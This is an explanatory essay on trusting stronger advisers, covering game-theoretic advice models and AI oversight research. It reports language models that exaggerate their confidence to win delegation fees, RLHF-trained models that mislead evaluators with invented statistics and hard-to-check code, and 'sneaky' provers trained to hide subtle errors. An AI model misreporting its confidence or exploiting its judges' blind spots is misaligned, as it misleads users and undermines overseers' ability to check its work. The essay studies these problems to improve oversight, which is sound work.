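Suppose an engineer knows how much a client should spend on a bridge, and the client knows only that the figure lies between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The client wants to spend the right amount, but the engineer would like the client to spend 10 more. If the client believed the engineer's figure, the engineer would add 10 to the right amount. If the client then subtracted 10, the engineer would add 20. Any such correction gives the engineer a reason to add more, so the client cannot trust an exact figure.

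The client can trust a vaguer message. Suppose the engineer reports only whether the right amount is below or above 30. The client then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 15 if the amount is below 30 and 65 if it is above. When the right amount is exactly 30, the engineer wants the client to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the engineer is indifferent between the two messages. When the right amount is lower, the engineer prefers that the client spend 15, and when it is higher, 65. The engineer therefore has no reason to lie, but the client learns very little.

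If the engineer wants only 5 extra, he can credibly report three grades, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If he wants 25 or more extra, no message can be informative and the client always spends 50. Sobel and Crawford proved that in a broad class of such problems, the adviser reports only which range the truth lies in. They also proved that, under further assumptions, the advisee does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

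Communication can also fail when the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. Sobel notes that games in which messages don't directly affect payoffs always have what he calls a babbling equilibrium, where the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. The advisee in the 2020 training design that learns early to ignore all advice would be stuck in this kind of outcome.

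Advice is much more likely to be worth following if the adviser can prove what it claims. Suppose advisers can be vague but cannot lie, and each wants to look as good as possible. The best adviser will prove how good it is. The second-best is then the best of those still being vague, so it gains by proving its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining adviser in turn, until vagueness becomes a sign that an adviser has something to hide. Sobel adds that some facts can be proved in only one direction. A pianist can show by playing that they play at least this well, but not that they play no better, because they might be holding back. Similarly, a chess adviser can prove to a club player that a short checkmate works, but not that a quiet move is the best on the board.

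### An agent that is paid to be trusted

Many commercial AI systems have a simpler conflict of interest, because their developers earn money when people use them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that says how confident it is about a task before a user decides whether to hand the task over. Although the agent would also do the task, its stated confidence is advice about whether to rely on it.

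In each round the user can do the task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee to try. If a finished task is worth 10 to her, she values the effort of doing it herself at 4 and the fee is 1, she should delegate whenever the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows whether its chance on this task is high or low and reports one or the other. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report honestly and the rest report whatever earns the most fees. The user does not know which kind she has or how able it is, and she sees how the agent performs only if she delegates.

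Arghal and colleagues proved that, in the two-round game, honest reporting by the fee-seeking agents is not an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A fee-seeking agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence and collect the fee without losing its reputation.

How much such an agent exaggerates depends on what a failure would do to its reputation:

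- If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always claims high confidence.
- If one failure would lose her trust, it always claims high confidence only when it cares enough about the present fee compared with the next one. Otherwise it exaggerates some of the time.

In the second case, a patient agent exaggerates more often the more the user trusts it, because a trusting user is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck. An agent may also understate its confidence to avoid being tested on a task, but only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

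Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. Where the best strategy was always to claim high confidence, it did so on only 72% of the hard tasks.

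The exaggeration persisted when the model had to judge its own chances of being right on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Inside the game, its confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time inside it.

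Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the model's reports at face value in the first experiment loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knows exactly how the model exaggerates still suffers 71% of that loss, because the model gives the same report for many easy and hard tasks, and no amount of scepticism lets her tell them apart. These figures come from one model playing against an idealised user who updates her beliefs perfectly, so they are a better guide to the kind of damage to expect than to its size in practice.

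### Learning whom to follow without judging motives

An advisee with several sources of advice can avoid guessing at their motives and simply keep score. The theory of learning with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, supplies a method with a guarantee that holds however the advisers behave. It works as follows:

1. Give each adviser a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an adviser at random, with chances in proportion to the weights, and follow it.
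3. Afterwards, give every adviser a loss between 0 for perfect advice and 1 for the worst possible, including the advisers not followed.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where η is a fixed number that sets how quickly the weights react.

Regret is the advisee's expected total loss minus the total loss of whichever single adviser turns out to have been best. With *N* advisers, *T* rounds and $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, it satisfies

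$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

For 100 rounds and three advisers, the limit is about 7.4 extra mistakes. If the best of the three gives bad advice 10 times, the advisee can expect to make at most about 17.4 mistakes, even if the other two are hostile, work together and adapt to the advisee's past choices.

The proof tracks the sum of the advisers' weights. When the advisee's expected loss in a round is large, advisers with much of the total weight gave bad advice, so the sum shrinks. But the sum never falls below the weight of the best adviser, which shrinks only when that adviser errs. The advisee therefore cannot keep losing much more than the best adviser does. This argument bounds regret by $\ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$, and the value of η above minimizes this bound.

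The advisee can count its own judgement as one of the advisers. With one outside adviser of unknown type and 100 rounds, it can then expect at most about 5.9 more mistakes than if it had always relied on itself, and at most about 5.9 more than if it had always followed the adviser. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the adviser is to be friendly, and the limit holds even if a hostile adviser gives good advice for fifty rounds before it starts giving bad advice.

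The guarantee depends on two assumptions that often fail for the advisees who most need help. The first is that the advisee sees how every adviser's recommendation would have turned out, including those it did not follow. This is realistic for weather forecasts, because the weather is the same whichever forecaster one believes. But a chess player sees only what happens after the move they played, and that move changes every later position on which the advisers might be scored. Some methods learn only from the results of the advice that was followed, but their guarantees are weaker.

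The second assumption is that no single round can be ruinous. The limit of 7.4 is measured in units of the loss from the worst possible round. If the worst outcome is a lost pawn, losing 7.4 of them over a hundred decisions may be acceptable in order to find a good adviser, but if it is the trap door, or a flawed drug that kills the people who take it, the same limit allows it to happen seven times.

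## Training experiments: strong advisers and weaker judges

Keeping score lets an advisee choose among the advisers it already has. The qualities of those advisers depend on their training and on who or what determines the reward. In chess and Go, the rules determine it, so a program learns from whether it wins, even if nobody recognises its moves as good.

Health advice has no such signal. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learnt to continue all kinds of text, including a lot about illnesses and their treatment. It probably held enough medical knowledge to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum. But someone who described their symptoms to it might get what a random forum user would have written, because that was a plausible continuation. AI safety researchers call a model like this *narrowly superhuman* if it is able to outdo the people who train or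 use it in some area, even if they can't get it to do so.

Developers can train a model on examples of good answers, but it then learns to do about as well as the people who wrote them. They can also ask people to rate the model's answers and reward it for high ratings. Its answers can then become better than anything the raters could write, as long as the raters can still recognise an improvement. Once they can't, the model is rewarded for whatever looks better to them. For example, a patient may rate a confident answer that recommends three tests above a correct one that recommends waiting a week.

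In 2021, a proposal circulated among AI safety researchers to practise on this problem with a method called sandwiching. It starts with a model that knows more about medicine than patients do but less than doctors do. Patients train the model, using any tools that help them judge its answers. Doctors take part only at the end, when they check how good the advice has become. If the patients succeed, the same tools might work on a model that knows more than any doctor.

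One reason for doubt is that business owners and lawyers have had a similar problem for centuries. The lawyer can write a contract but does not know exactly what the owner wants it to achieve, and the owner cannot judge the draft. An owner who is also a lawyer would usually still get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Sandwiching would also fail to detect a hostile adviser that gives good advice whenever it expects a doctor to check.

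### People as judges

Developers commonly train chat models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a sample of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the chat model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model probably won't penalize it.

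Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this procedure makes models better at misleading people when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks with known right answers:

- Reading: the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
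- Programming: the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learnt from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chat models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

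| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than if they had tossed a coin.

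Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards, it argued consistently for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selected quotations from the passage. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on running a few tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but evaluators easily found its error because the code was tidy.

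A program can pass two easy tests and still be wrong, so one could object that the programming reward had the flaw built in. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The objection does not apply to the Chatbot Arena reward, which came from ordinary users comparing answers.

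Lack of effort by the evaluators does not explain the results either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding models for what people approve of.

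The time limits restrict what we can conclude from the experiment. Three minutes is not enough to read a passage of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the evaluators lacked time rather than ability. Real raters are often short of time too, but an evaluator given an hour might have caught many of the mistakes. The models were also small, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but its mistakes could be harder to spot.

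Practising with deliberately hostile advisers may produce detection methods that fail on advisers that have learnt to mislead by seeking approval. Earlier researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared, and others showed that a simple detector could use the model's internal activity to pick out the flawed programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, it did little better than chance.

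### A weaker model as the judge

People are slow and expensive judges, and experimenters cannot easily vary how capable they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced them with small language models. They trained a small model on the right answers to a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The large model might copy the small one's mistakes, or it might learn the intended task from the labels and use knowledge it already had to do it better.

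Their measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), compares the large model trained on weak labels with the same model trained on the right answers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{trained on right answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model solves 30% of a set of chess puzzles, and the strong model would solve 80% after training on the correct answers. If the strong model solves 50% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered 20 of the 50 points between them, a PGR of 40%. If it copied the weak model perfectly, its PGR would be zero.

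The chess part of the experiment used puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model had to find the best first move. Each weak model learnt from 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the strong one. PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest weak models. For a given weak model, PGR also fell as the strong model grew, so a larger share of the extra ability went unused.

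Some strong models solved fewer chess puzzles after learning from a much weaker model than they would have without that training. The models had already seen many chess games and could solve some puzzles beforehand. A strong chess adviser that learns from a club player's corrections could likewise become a worse adviser.

Burns and colleagues raised PGR on the puzzles by adding two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. The weakest model labelled puzzles for the next larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the one above it, and so on. The gains were greatest for the largest models. The method helped only a little on ordinary language tasks, and not at all when the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. People might similarly train an adviser slightly stronger than themselves and use it to help train the next.

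The preference task is closer to judging advice than the chess puzzles are, and it gave the worst results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. On the language tasks, it was often above 50% for the largest models. An extra training term that rewarded the strong model for keeping to its own confident predictions raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the weak and strong models was widest.

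Two features of the set-up may make the results look better than they would be for a superhuman adviser. First, the strong models had been trained on text written by people, including games between players rated 1800 or higher, so they had already been exposed to the level of play the puzzles required. Nobody can supply a model with examples of play beyond any human or machine. Second, large models may find it easier to imitate people than to imitate smaller models, because they have been trained on so much human writing. If so, an adviser trained on human labels would copy more of the mistakes in those labels.

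The strong models in this experiment copied labels and were not rewarded for persuading anyone. The main danger was that they would inherit the judge's mistakes, whereas the models that Wen and colleagues trained had an incentive to exploit those mistakes. Both experiments used models that are several generations old as of 2026, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

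### Teaching a judge to check

In both experiments, the judge's weaknesses stayed fixed while the stronger model trained. An alternative is to train the judge as well, against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game between two programs. The adviser is a powerful but untrustworthy *prover*, and the judge is a weaker but trustworthy *verifier*.

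Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The verifier's goal is to answer correctly, while the prover's goal is always to get the answer "yes", so their goals conflict only when there is no plus sign. In training, the prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the picture, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover pointed to the patch that most resembled one, and the verifier rejected it.

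A reliable arrangement has two properties, which Anil and colleagues borrow from the theory of mathematical proof. It is *complete* if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is no.

Whether training leads to such an arrangement depends on who commits first. Suppose the prover fixes its way of sending messages, and the verifier then adapts to it. If the messages differed at all between pictures with and without a plus sign, the difference would help the verifier say "no" in the right places. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this flooding the zone, after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that people cannot tell what is true.

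If the verifier commits to a rule first, it can look where the prover points and say "yes" only if it sees a plus sign there. The prover then does best by pointing to a real plus sign whenever it can. Anil and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of this version are exactly the complete and sound arrangements, provided a suitable checking rule exists and the verifier has to choose its rule before seeing the picture. A verifier that had already seen the picture could choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever was right, without learning to check anything.

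When the prover and verifier choose at the same time, a good arrangement is still stable, but so is the babbling outcome that Sobel describes, in which the verifier ignores the prover.

Anil and colleagues tried the game on two algorithmic tasks, and their verifiers learnt to get reliable information from untrusted provers. The checking still worked when the experimenters froze the verifier and optimised messages directly to fool it. Verifiers trained only with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. A chess player who practises only with engines that give honest advice may be easy to deceive too.

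### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

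That result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correctness made mistakes less misleading. The two results are compatible if rewarding correctness removes the incentive to mislead but adds no incentive to be clear. A reader may be unsure about a confusing solution without being misled by it.

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller verifier, and gave the prover two roles. As a *helpful* prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a *sneaky* prover, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Both roles use the same model with different instructions, and the sneaky version asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Training proceeds in rounds:

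1. The verifier trains on solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. The prover trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, in a randomly chosen role for each problem.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Solutions from this round then go into the verifier's training material for the next.

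The prover and the verifier restart from their original state in every round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. The two models also train on separate sets of problems.

The verifier gives each solution a score, and it learns by comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. If their scores are $V_r$ and $V_w$, it assigns the right one a probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_r - V_w)}}$$

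of being the better of the two, and training pushes this probability up. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with solutions in place of players. If the right solution scores 2 higher, the probability is about 88%.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and its reward depends on how far each one scores above the batch's average, a margin written here as *v*:

| | Score above average by *v* | Score at or below average |
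|---|---|---|
| Solution fits the role (right if helpful, wrong if sneaky) | +*v* | −1 |
| Solution does not fit the role | −*v* | −1 |

A helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing, and a sneaky prover loses one for a wrong solution with an obvious blunder.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the prover's role and the verifier's score to any that did. This reward is closer to their theory, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two provers soon developed different writing styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising which prover had written a solution instead of checking the arithmetic. A very small program could tell the two provers apart throughout this training. Under the reward in the table, it could do so in the first round but hardly at all in the last. A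 difference in style would help an advisee facing a hostile adviser, but it is a poor basis for training because the next hostile adviser may write differently.

### What the verifier and the readers learnt

The verifier became harder to fool. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training before its wrong solutions looked as good as right ones. Because the two provers share a model, training for one role could have interfered with the other, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers only to fool the verifier, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attackers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier trained with one hundredth as much computing power as the prover. Against a verifier trained with one thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attacker still succeeded in most of the five rounds.

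These tests show that the verifier became harder to fool, but they don't rule out fooling it. Kirchner and colleagues did not try many of the known attacks on language models.

The sneaky solutions that did succeed became more subtle. One early example contains a string of obvious errors, such as 3 × 60 = 150. In a later one, two flatmates are splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas of the rooms correctly, but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounds this up to four gallons and concludes that each flatmate pays $100. Three gallons are enough, so each should pay $75. Every other step is sound, so a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

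In the main trial with people, the only provers whose solutions were used were helpful ones. The trial also included some solutions from the original model and from the one trained purely for correctness. Seventy-five readers had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they made nearly 16,000 judgements in total. Half the solutions they saw were right. Readers judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, which resembled human-written mathematics, and it solved many more problems than that model.

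Nobody had trained the prover on these readers' verdicts, so what made solutions easier for a small model to check also seems to have made them easier for people to check. This is good evidence that people can catch a helpful prover's accidental mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they can catch deliberate deception.

Only a pilot study, with ten readers and a one-minute limit, tested the sneaky solutions on people. The readers' accuracy fell from round to round, as expected if the flaws were getting harder to see. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. If the decline is real, the sneaky prover got better at fooling people even as the verifier got better at catching its flaws.

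The same pilot included solutions from a simpler version of the game without roles. In that version, the prover trained only to convince the verifier, until over 80% of its answers were wrong. The verifier then trained on the mixture of right and wrong solutions. This setup resembles RLHF with a judge retrained after each round. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but readers' accuracy did not change significantly.

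The method also depends on the relative sizes of the prover and verifier. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One solution to a question about a man's age ended with a dollar amount. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They did not tune the training separately for each size, though, so better settings might make the method work across a wider range of sizes.

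### The price of legibility

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to follow than those of the model trained only for correctness, but fewer of them were right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

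Some of it may come from using the same text both to solve a problem and to explain the solution. A language model solves problems better when it writes out intermediate steps, and these steps help most when it can write them in any form. Requiring them to also be a clear explanation is like requiring a mathematician to do all their rough work in textbook prose. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model find the answer and training another to explain it.

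Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a *solver* only to get answers right, then froze it. A *translator* rewrote each of the solver's solutions in a form the verifier could check. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator had to argue for a wrong one and received the correct answer so that it could avoid giving it. The verifier and translators took turns training, much as before.

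They used small, older models. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative than it looks, because Kim and Lee's version of that game didn't let the prover do rough work before writing its solution. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's poor score.

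They also ran no trials with people. The translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but not how much it improves legibility or whether readers could judge the translations more accurately than the solver's own work.

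When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the faithful translator must still present its answer. Kim and Lee's theoretical game rewards the translator more for being more convincing, even in these cases. In the actual training, they tried to discourage this by penalising the more convincing solutions to problems the solver got wrong. But with the settings they used, a solution that scored below average was penalised even more, so the translator still had some reason to make wrong answers reasonably convincing.

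Because the two jobs are separate, the explanation also does not have to describe how the solver found its answer. This does not matter when checking a sum, because an argument's validity does not depend on who thought of it. But it would matter to someone who wanted to know why the adviser had recommended something, for instance to find out whether it had an aim of its own.

### How this differs from the chess proposal

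These games come close to the chess design that Miller and colleagues proposed, with a strong helper, a strong saboteur and a weaker party who does not know which one it is facing. The largest difference is that these games require someone to know the right answers, which Kirchner and colleagues needed to train the verifier and to reward both provers. In the chess design, the programs learn from the results of games, so nobody needs to know the best move in any position. But nobody can tell from the result of a game which recommendations mattered.

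For endgames with few pieces, experimenters could use a tablebase as the answer key when training a prover to argue for moves and a small verifier to check the arguments. Kirchner and colleagues hope that habits of clear explanation learned on questions with known answers will carry over to questions that nobody can answer yet, but they could not test this because they trained on a single set of problems.

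A prover also writes only one solution per problem, and the verifier judges each solution separately, so the prover gains nothing by being honest now in order to deceive later. A verifier that has learned to find flaws in arguments has therefore had no practice with a hostile adviser that builds trust first.

The verifier only scores a solution, whereas a chess advisee must choose between the recommended move and its own, and may do best to ignore the adviser entirely. Kirchner and colleagues also kept the two prover roles equally likely throughout, so they could not measure how rare helpful provers would have to become before listening stopped being worthwhile. That threshold is the main quantity of interest in the chess proposal. Varying the proportion of helpful provers, and giving the verifier an answer of its own to fall back on, would make the two designs more similar.

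The skill gap is also limited, despite the thousandfold difference in computing power. The problems are easy enough for a small model to check, and most of the readers could presumably have solved them in a few minutes. They were weak judges only because of the 45-second limit. More time would not close a gap like the one between a club chess player and a chess engine.

School mathematics problems also have short solutions that a reader can follow one step at a time. Kirchner and colleagues note that some knowledge does not come in this form. For example, people recognise a familiar face at once but struggle to explain how they know whose it is. The best move in a chess position may be similar if its only justification is a search through millions of variations. A translator could not turn that search into an argument a club player can check. An adviser trained to be checkable would have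 to recommend a simpler move, and the legibility tax would be the games the player lost as a result.

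## What weaker people gain from an honest, stronger adviser

A weak player who has to find the moves that follow may win more often after a simpler move than after the strongest one. Players who copy an engine's recommendation often cannot follow it up. An honest adviser can therefore still leave its advisee worse off than a weaker adviser would. Experiments without any deception show how much harm the skill gap does by itself.

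### Playing well with a weak partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, paired strong chess programs with weak ones. The standard strong program was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, which they ran at a strength of about 3050 Elo. The weak one was Maia, which imitates people instead of trying to win. They used the version trained on games by players rated 1100 on Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the players there. Each side in a game consisted of one strong program and one weak one, in one of two formats:

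- Tag team: before every move, a coin toss decides which of the two partners plays it, and they cannot consult each other.
- Hand and brain: the strong program names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one decides which knight to move and where. People also play this variant, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he often picks worse moves because they suit a weaker partner.

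Hand and brain is closer to advice than the tag team is. But the tag team tests whether the stronger partner steers towards positions the weaker player can handle alone, which an adviser also has to do.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of partner for Maia. The *tree* agent searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, but uses Maia to suggest and evaluate moves, so it explores the games that weak players would play. The *expector* agent uses models of the other players to predict what they will do. In the tag team, it works through all four results of the next two coin tosses and picks the move with the best average winning chance. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. The *attuned* agent is a copy of Leela trained further on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

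Each agent then played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of points won, so 50% means the agent was as good a partner as Leela.

| Agent | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela at ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |

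All three were much worse chess players than Leela but better partners. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 14% against Leela is about 315 points weaker than Leela, and a team that scores 66.5% against Leela's team is about 120 points stronger than that team. But weakness alone does not make a good partner. When a second copy of Maia replaced the strong program, its team scored 7.5% in the tag team and 27.5% in hand and brain.

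### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out where the extra points came from, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela. The expector's partner reduced it by 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on the other team. The expector's moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than the opposing Leela's, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than the opposing Maia's, a difference four times as large.

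That difference has two sources. The expector can make the game easier for its own partner or harder for the opposing Maia. Hamade and colleagues tested these separately. A version that only set traps for the opposing Maia scored 62.5% against Leela's team, and one that only tried to help its partner scored 57%.

Traps help a club player against another club player, but someone asking an oracle about the chemistry of a drug has no opponent to trap. The 57% is therefore the better guide to what an adviser gains by adapting to its advisee, and it corresponds to only about 50 Elo points.

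The hand-and-brain games show that incomplete advice can do harm. When the strong program's choice of piece got Maia to switch from its own move to the intended one, the team's winning chances were 4 to 6 points higher than if Maia had chosen freely. But when told to move a knight, for example, Maia sometimes chose a different knight move from the one intended, and the advice then lowered the team's chances by 1 to 2 points. The expector was the only agent that improved its partner's moves on average, by about 0.3 points. The tree agent made its partner's moves slightly worse but still had the best results in this format, apparently because its choices led the opponents into larger mistakes.

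The agents' results also depended on having the partner they were designed for. An expector designed for an 1100-rated partner scored 65.5% or more with that partner, but only 53% with a Maia trained on 1900-rated players. After the same switch, the tree agent scored 41.5%, worse than Leela. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents designed for weak players take bigger risks to set traps, and that the stronger Maia on the other team avoids these traps.

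Matching the partner's strength was not enough either. The expector scored 44% with a weakened version of Stockfish that played at the same level as the 1100-rated Maia but in a very different style. It did better with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, scoring a median of 53.3% using only a generic model of players with similar ratings. It beat Leela's team by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23. For one player rated 1650, replacing the generic model with a model of that player raised the score from 57% to 68%.

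An adviser that treats everyone with the same rating alike could thus lose much of its benefit. However, the expector had an almost ideal opportunity to learn its partner's habits, because all the partners were programs and it could run a copy of its partner, which no adviser can do with a person.

### Predicting a player's moves

The best available substitute is a program that predicts what people will do. Suppose an engine is choosing between two moves to recommend. The first gives the player a 90% chance of winning if they find the right follow-up and 20% if they miss it. The second gives them a 55% chance whatever they do next. If an 1100-rated player finds the follow-up one time in five, the first move gives them a 34% chance of winning (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20), so the engine should recommend the second. If a 1900-rated player finds it seven times in ten, the first move gives them a 69%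 chance and is the better recommendation. To choose correctly for each player, the engine needs to estimate how often they would find the follow-up.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that supplies such estimates. The model, trained on 169 million Lichess games, takes the current position and both players' rating bands and gives a probability for every move. Its top prediction matched the move a person actually played 53.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the best earlier Maia model and 44.5% for Leela. No model could come close to 100%, because even the same person does not always play the same move in the same position.

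For an adviser, the more important improvement is that the predictions change more consistently with skill. The earlier Maia used nine separate models, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. They could predict that players at one level would find a move, that slightly better players would blunder, and that players one level higher would find it again. An adviser that relied on them to pick a move just above a player's level would often pick badly. Maia-2 covers all levels in one model. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of test positions, against 1% for the earlier models. Most positions still had at least one dip, but Tang and colleagues chose not to force the predictions to be smooth because some differences between levels may be real.

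In Maia-2, changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% for the opponent's rating. This fits the idea that people choose moves mostly based on the position on the board, not on who they are playing.

Maia-2 is only a component for an adviser, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether it helps anyone learn or choose better moves. In their one experiment with people, Lichess players who challenged a bot were randomly matched with either Maia-2 or the older Maia. Of those who played Maia-2, 41.2% wanted a rematch, compared with 40.3% for the older Maia. Maia-2 also puts everyone rated above 2000 in a single group, so it cannot distinguish a strong amateur from a world champion.

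### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Adapting advice to a player's present ability limits how much of the adviser's strength the player can use. The adviser could instead raise that ability by teaching the player the ideas they need to understand its moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested this with the four grandmasters, who at first rarely found AlphaZero's moves. The journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports how much they learnt.

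The difficulty was to find something to teach when nobody knew in advance what AlphaZero had discovered. Schut and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something AlphaZero learnt late in training.
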